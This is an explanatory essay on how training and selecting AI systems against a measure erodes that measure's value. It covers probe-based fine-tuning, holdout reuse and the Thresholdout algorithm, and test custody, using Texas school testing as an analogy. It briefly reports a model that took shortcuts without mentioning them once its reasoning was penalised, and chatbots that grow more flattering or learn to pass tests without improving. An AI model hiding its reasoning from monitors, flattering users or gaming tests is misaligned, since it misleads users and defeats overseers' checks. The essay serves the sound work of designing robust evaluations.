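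Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test:

| Correlation between | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| The three other tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| The state tests and the other tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, so a researcher who looked only at pupils would probably have accepted the state test as valid. But the state was using the scores to judge schools, and schools with high averages on the state test did not tend to have high averages on the other tests. Across schools, the state maths test correlated 0.02 with the other maths test (95% interval about −0.43 to 0.46), while the other maths test correlated 0.78 with a science test (0.52 to 0.91). The sample was small, at 20 schools, and not representative,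 but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between these correlations.

### How much value a measure loses

Training on a measure doesn't always ruin it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with probes, small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. They trained models to be less toxic using probes that detect toxic text, then measured how much accuracy the probes lost.

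Toxicity was easier to detect after training on preferences derived from the probes than after training with classifier-based methods, which the researchers had not expected. They also tried training against several probes at once, but this brought little practical benefit because training new probes afterwards restored high accuracy. The model still contained the information about toxicity, even where the old probes had become worse at detecting it.

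Developers can refresh a reward model in the same way. A new probe needs examples that somebody has correctly labelled as toxic or harmless, but a new reward model learns from users' ratings, so it will repeat any mistakes that users make consistently. Refreshing it removes only the errors specific to the old model.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a less encouraging result from a small training run in which Google accidentally also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%. However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

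### Passing a test and training to pass it

A thought experiment from AI safety shows how much can depend on whether a developer trains on a test or only selects with it. Suppose that 10% of the systems a developer might build are good, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of good systems and 90% of bad ones. Of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones pass. If the developer builds systems without using the test and launches the first one that passes, that system has a 50% chance of being good.

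Now suppose the developer trains each system until it passes. If a small change can make a bad system pass without making it good, training will probably make that change. All 100 systems then pass, and the chance that any given one is good is still about 10%.

A company looking for a French speaker faces a similar choice. It can ask passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. If it instead puts up a poster offering a prize for translating that sentence, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

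The 50% figure depends on having a good test and a reasonable supply of good systems. If only 1% of systems are good, and good ones are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the odds that a system is good from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Several weak tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. Passing seven such tests would raise the odds to 128:99, or 56%, but passing seven tests that a system can pass through flattery would raise them much less. Even with independent errors, if each test passes 90% of good systems and 45% of bad ones, the developer would have to build about 118 systems on average to find one that passes all seven.

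The calculation also assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success, but a company's candidates share training methods and people. Suppose a company's method is equally likely to produce good systems 20% of the time or never. The expected share of good systems is still 10%. If the company keeps building systems until one passes, it will eventually get a pass even with the useless method. With the working method, 18 in every 26 passes (69%) come from good systems, so the overall chance that the passing system is good is about 35% instead of 50%. A developer should therefore treat repeated failures as evidence against the method, and not just try again.

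### When training on the test is the better choice

Critics of the thought experiment reply that training on a test may also make more of the systems good. The chance that a passing system is good depends on both effects:

odds that a passing system is good = (chance that a good system passes / chance that a bad system passes) × odds that any system is good

Training usually reduces the first factor, but it can increase the second:

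| What the developer does | Share of systems that are good | How much likelier a good system is to pass | Chance that a passing system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the test back | 10% | 9 times | 50% |
| Trains on it, and bad systems learn to pass | 10% | Equally likely | 10% |
| Trains on it, and more systems become good | 25% | 3 times | 50% |
| Trains on it, and most systems become good | 60% | Equally likely | 60% |

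In the last row, the test no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones, but the developer still gets a better result than by holding the test back. Critics argue that this is most likely when the test influences a system early in training, before the system can find a way around it.

Cost can also favour training on the test. In the original example only 18% of systems pass, so the developer has to build between five and six on average. A company that can afford only one full training run, and will launch whatever it gets, has a 10% chance of a good system if it holds the test back. It would do better to train on the test if that raises the share of good systems at all. As a compromise, the critics recommend using the test on cheap trial runs to find out which training method works best, then using that method for the expensive run.

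As the critics say, holding a measure back isn't always best for the system. But when a developer trains on the test, nearly every system passes it, whether the outcome is the 10% in the second row or the 60% in the last. The developer can tell these outcomes apart only with a measure it has not trained on. It can therefore train on most of its measures, provided it holds back at least one that would reveal the damage.

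### How selection leaks

Choosing between versions is gentler than training on a measure, but it also makes the measure less reliable. Suppose that a developer tests 20 versions that are all equally good. Random error will make some look better than others, and on average the best score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high. (The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an average.)

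| Equally good versions tested | Average overestimate for the winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With 393 people per version, each version's average has a standard error of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the best-scoring of the 20 versions will appear about 0.09 standard deviations better than it is. That is nearly half the effect that three weeks with a flattering chatbot had on people's satisfaction with their social lives.

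The developer can easily remove this error by measuring the winner again with a new group of 393 people. If the versions are equally good, the apparent advantage disappears. The developer should report the second result instead of the first.

Using new raters doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. In the worked example at the start, half of the gain from selecting highly rated replies came from flattery, and new raters would like that flattery just as much. Repeating this selection with each new generation can make the chatbot steadily more flattering, even if every test uses new raters.

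A measure can also become less useful without being used in training or formal selection, for instance if staff have a target for it, like OpenAI's reported goal for daily users. Training on a closely related measure has a similar effect, as when a developer rewards low sycophancy scores from one AI grader and then checks the result with another that misses the same kinds of sycophancy.

### A test set that developers can use repeatedly

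Collecting new data for every test is expensive, so machine learning researchers often set aside one group of examples, called a holdout set, and reuse it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how badly this can go wrong in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that nothing could predict the labels better than guessing. They used half for training and half as the holdout set.

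The researchers then followed an ordinary procedure. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but only 50% on new data. The holdout accuracy was misleading because they had already used that set to choose the attributes.

Their solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the developer can learn about the holdout set. The developer can't see the set directly, but can submit any question with an average as its answer, such as how accurate a classifier is:

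1. The algorithm calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training-set average, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold for what counts as close. If the threshold is four percentage points and a classifier scores 72% in training and 71% on the holdout set, the developer will usually get back 72%. If the holdout score is 60%, the developer will get back a figure near 60% and use up one unit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the researchers could still build a good classifier.

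Dwork and colleagues also prove a more general limit on the risk from reusing a test. If all the answers so far fit into *k* bits of information, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^*k* times what it would have been on new data. Ten pass-or-fail answers are ten bits, so they raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most about one in a thousand (2^10 is 1,024). A single score reported to three decimal places can carry nearly as much information as all ten answers. A developer who wants to keep using a test should therefore ask only whether a version passed.

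These methods protect only against chance. If users in both halves of the data liked the same false answers, the two averages would agree and Thresholdout would not detect the error. The algorithm also needs a fixed set of data, but each new version of a chatbot requires new answers from people, so it would be more useful for choosing a reward model. A company could take old conversations whose users had answered a follow-up survey, set half of them aside, and test which of many reward models best predicts regret.

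### Rotation, secrecy and separate custody

A developer can rotate its questions so that systems can't learn the answers to specific ones. Texas changed the questions on its school tests every year, but the new ones were so similar to the old ones that schools could still prepare for them. Rotation works better if it also changes the kind of question, for instance from multiple choice to written answers, or from asking whether advice was helpful to asking what happened next.

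The drawback is that results from different questions are hard to compare. If a company changes all its questions at once, it can't tell whether users are better off or the new questions are easier. Texas dealt with this by using secret trial questions, which didn't count towards pupils' scores, to link one year's test to the next. Klein and colleagues suggest drawing questions from banks of thousands. NAEP gives each pupil only a sample of its questions, so it can cover far more material than one pupil could get through.

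Keeping a test secret makes it harder to prepare for, but also makes its flaws harder for outsiders to notice. Publishing retired questions is a reasonable compromise, as long as the new ones are different enough. Secrecy also doesn't prevent unintended overlap between training and the test, since a chatbot trained to please users may do well on a secret survey that rewards the same flattery.

A developer can't hide some measures from itself, so it needs a rule about how to use them. Google's policy, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or using their output as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix weaknesses in its training environments. That seems sensible, although the monitors still have some indirect influence on training.

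Separate custody means the people who run a test have no stake in the result. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils. For NAEP, a third party chose the schools and trained consultants ran the test, though some of them worked for the local school district. Klein and colleagues recommend using one set of tests for decisions about pupils and another, run by outsiders on samples of pupils, for decisions about teachers and schools. They also recommend periodic "audit testing", using an outside test to check whether the gains are real.

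In 2025 Anthropic tested some of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reported that the strong results for its reasoning models matched its own internal findings. This is useful evidence that OpenAI hadn't simply tuned those models to its own tests. But two companies that build similar chatbots may overlook the same problems, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement with a measure such as a survey of users' later lives.

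A custodian also needs a rule for what happens after a failure. If a company can keep adjusting a bad version and resubmitting it, the test gradually becomes part of the training. Even if the changes are random, a bad version with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven. The custodian should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many there were. After a failure, the company should look for the cause using other measures, and the custodian should test the next version with new questions.

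### What to train on, select with and reserve

Thumbs ratings help with training but are nearly useless as a check. The most informative checks, such as follow-up surveys and later exam results, are often slow and expensive to collect, so a developer loses fairly little by not training on them.

Deciding whether to keep a measure out of training is harder when the measure is both good and inexpensive. An answer key is too useful to leave out, so the developer should train on some kinds of problem and reserve others. Splitting similar questions at random would detect memorised answers but not narrow preparation, as Texas found. A developer that trains on an AI grader should likewise validate with people or with a grader that has different information, such as the user's circumstances.

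A reserved measure is only worth collecting if it can affect decisions. The developer should check it after choosing a version by other means, and delay the launch if the result is bad. This is still a choice between the new version and the old one, so it makes the measure slightly less independent, but one such decision per launch does much less damage than using the measure to rank 20 candidates.

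The following table applies this to a developer that trains mainly on user ratings:

| Measure | Errors shared with user ratings | How a system could improve it without helping | Cost | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, hearts and preferences | All | Flattery, confident mistakes, needless goodbyes | Very low | Train, alongside other signals |
| Reward model trained on ratings | Nearly all, plus its own | Length, formatting and other quirks | Very low | Train |
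| Satisfaction survey straight after use | Most | Flattery, momentary appeal | Low | Train or select |
| Time spent and return visits | Appeal, habit | Making it hard to leave | Very low | Select, but only to reject unpopular versions |
| Answer keys and program tests | Few | Preparing for familiar types of question | Low once written | Train on some types, reserve others |
| Later performance without the AI | Very few | Coaching people for the later test | High | Reserve |
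| AI grader reading transcripts | Plausible falsehoods | Stock phrases the grader likes | Low | Train or select |
| Experts and clinicians | Fluent mistakes, missing facts | Imitating the answers experts expect | High | Reserve |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome, as in *RLHS* | Few, if the outcome is easy to simulate | Hiding better options | Low | Train |
| Follow-up questions about the chatbot | Lasting fondness, uncorrected false beliefs | Leaving a good impression | Moderate | Select |
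| Follow-up questions about people's lives | Uncorrected false beliefs | Lowering people's standards | Moderate | Reserve |
| Heart rate and other bodily signals | Comfort from flattery or false reassurance | Avoiding upsetting subjects, suggesting breathing exercises | High | Reserve, for claims about the body |
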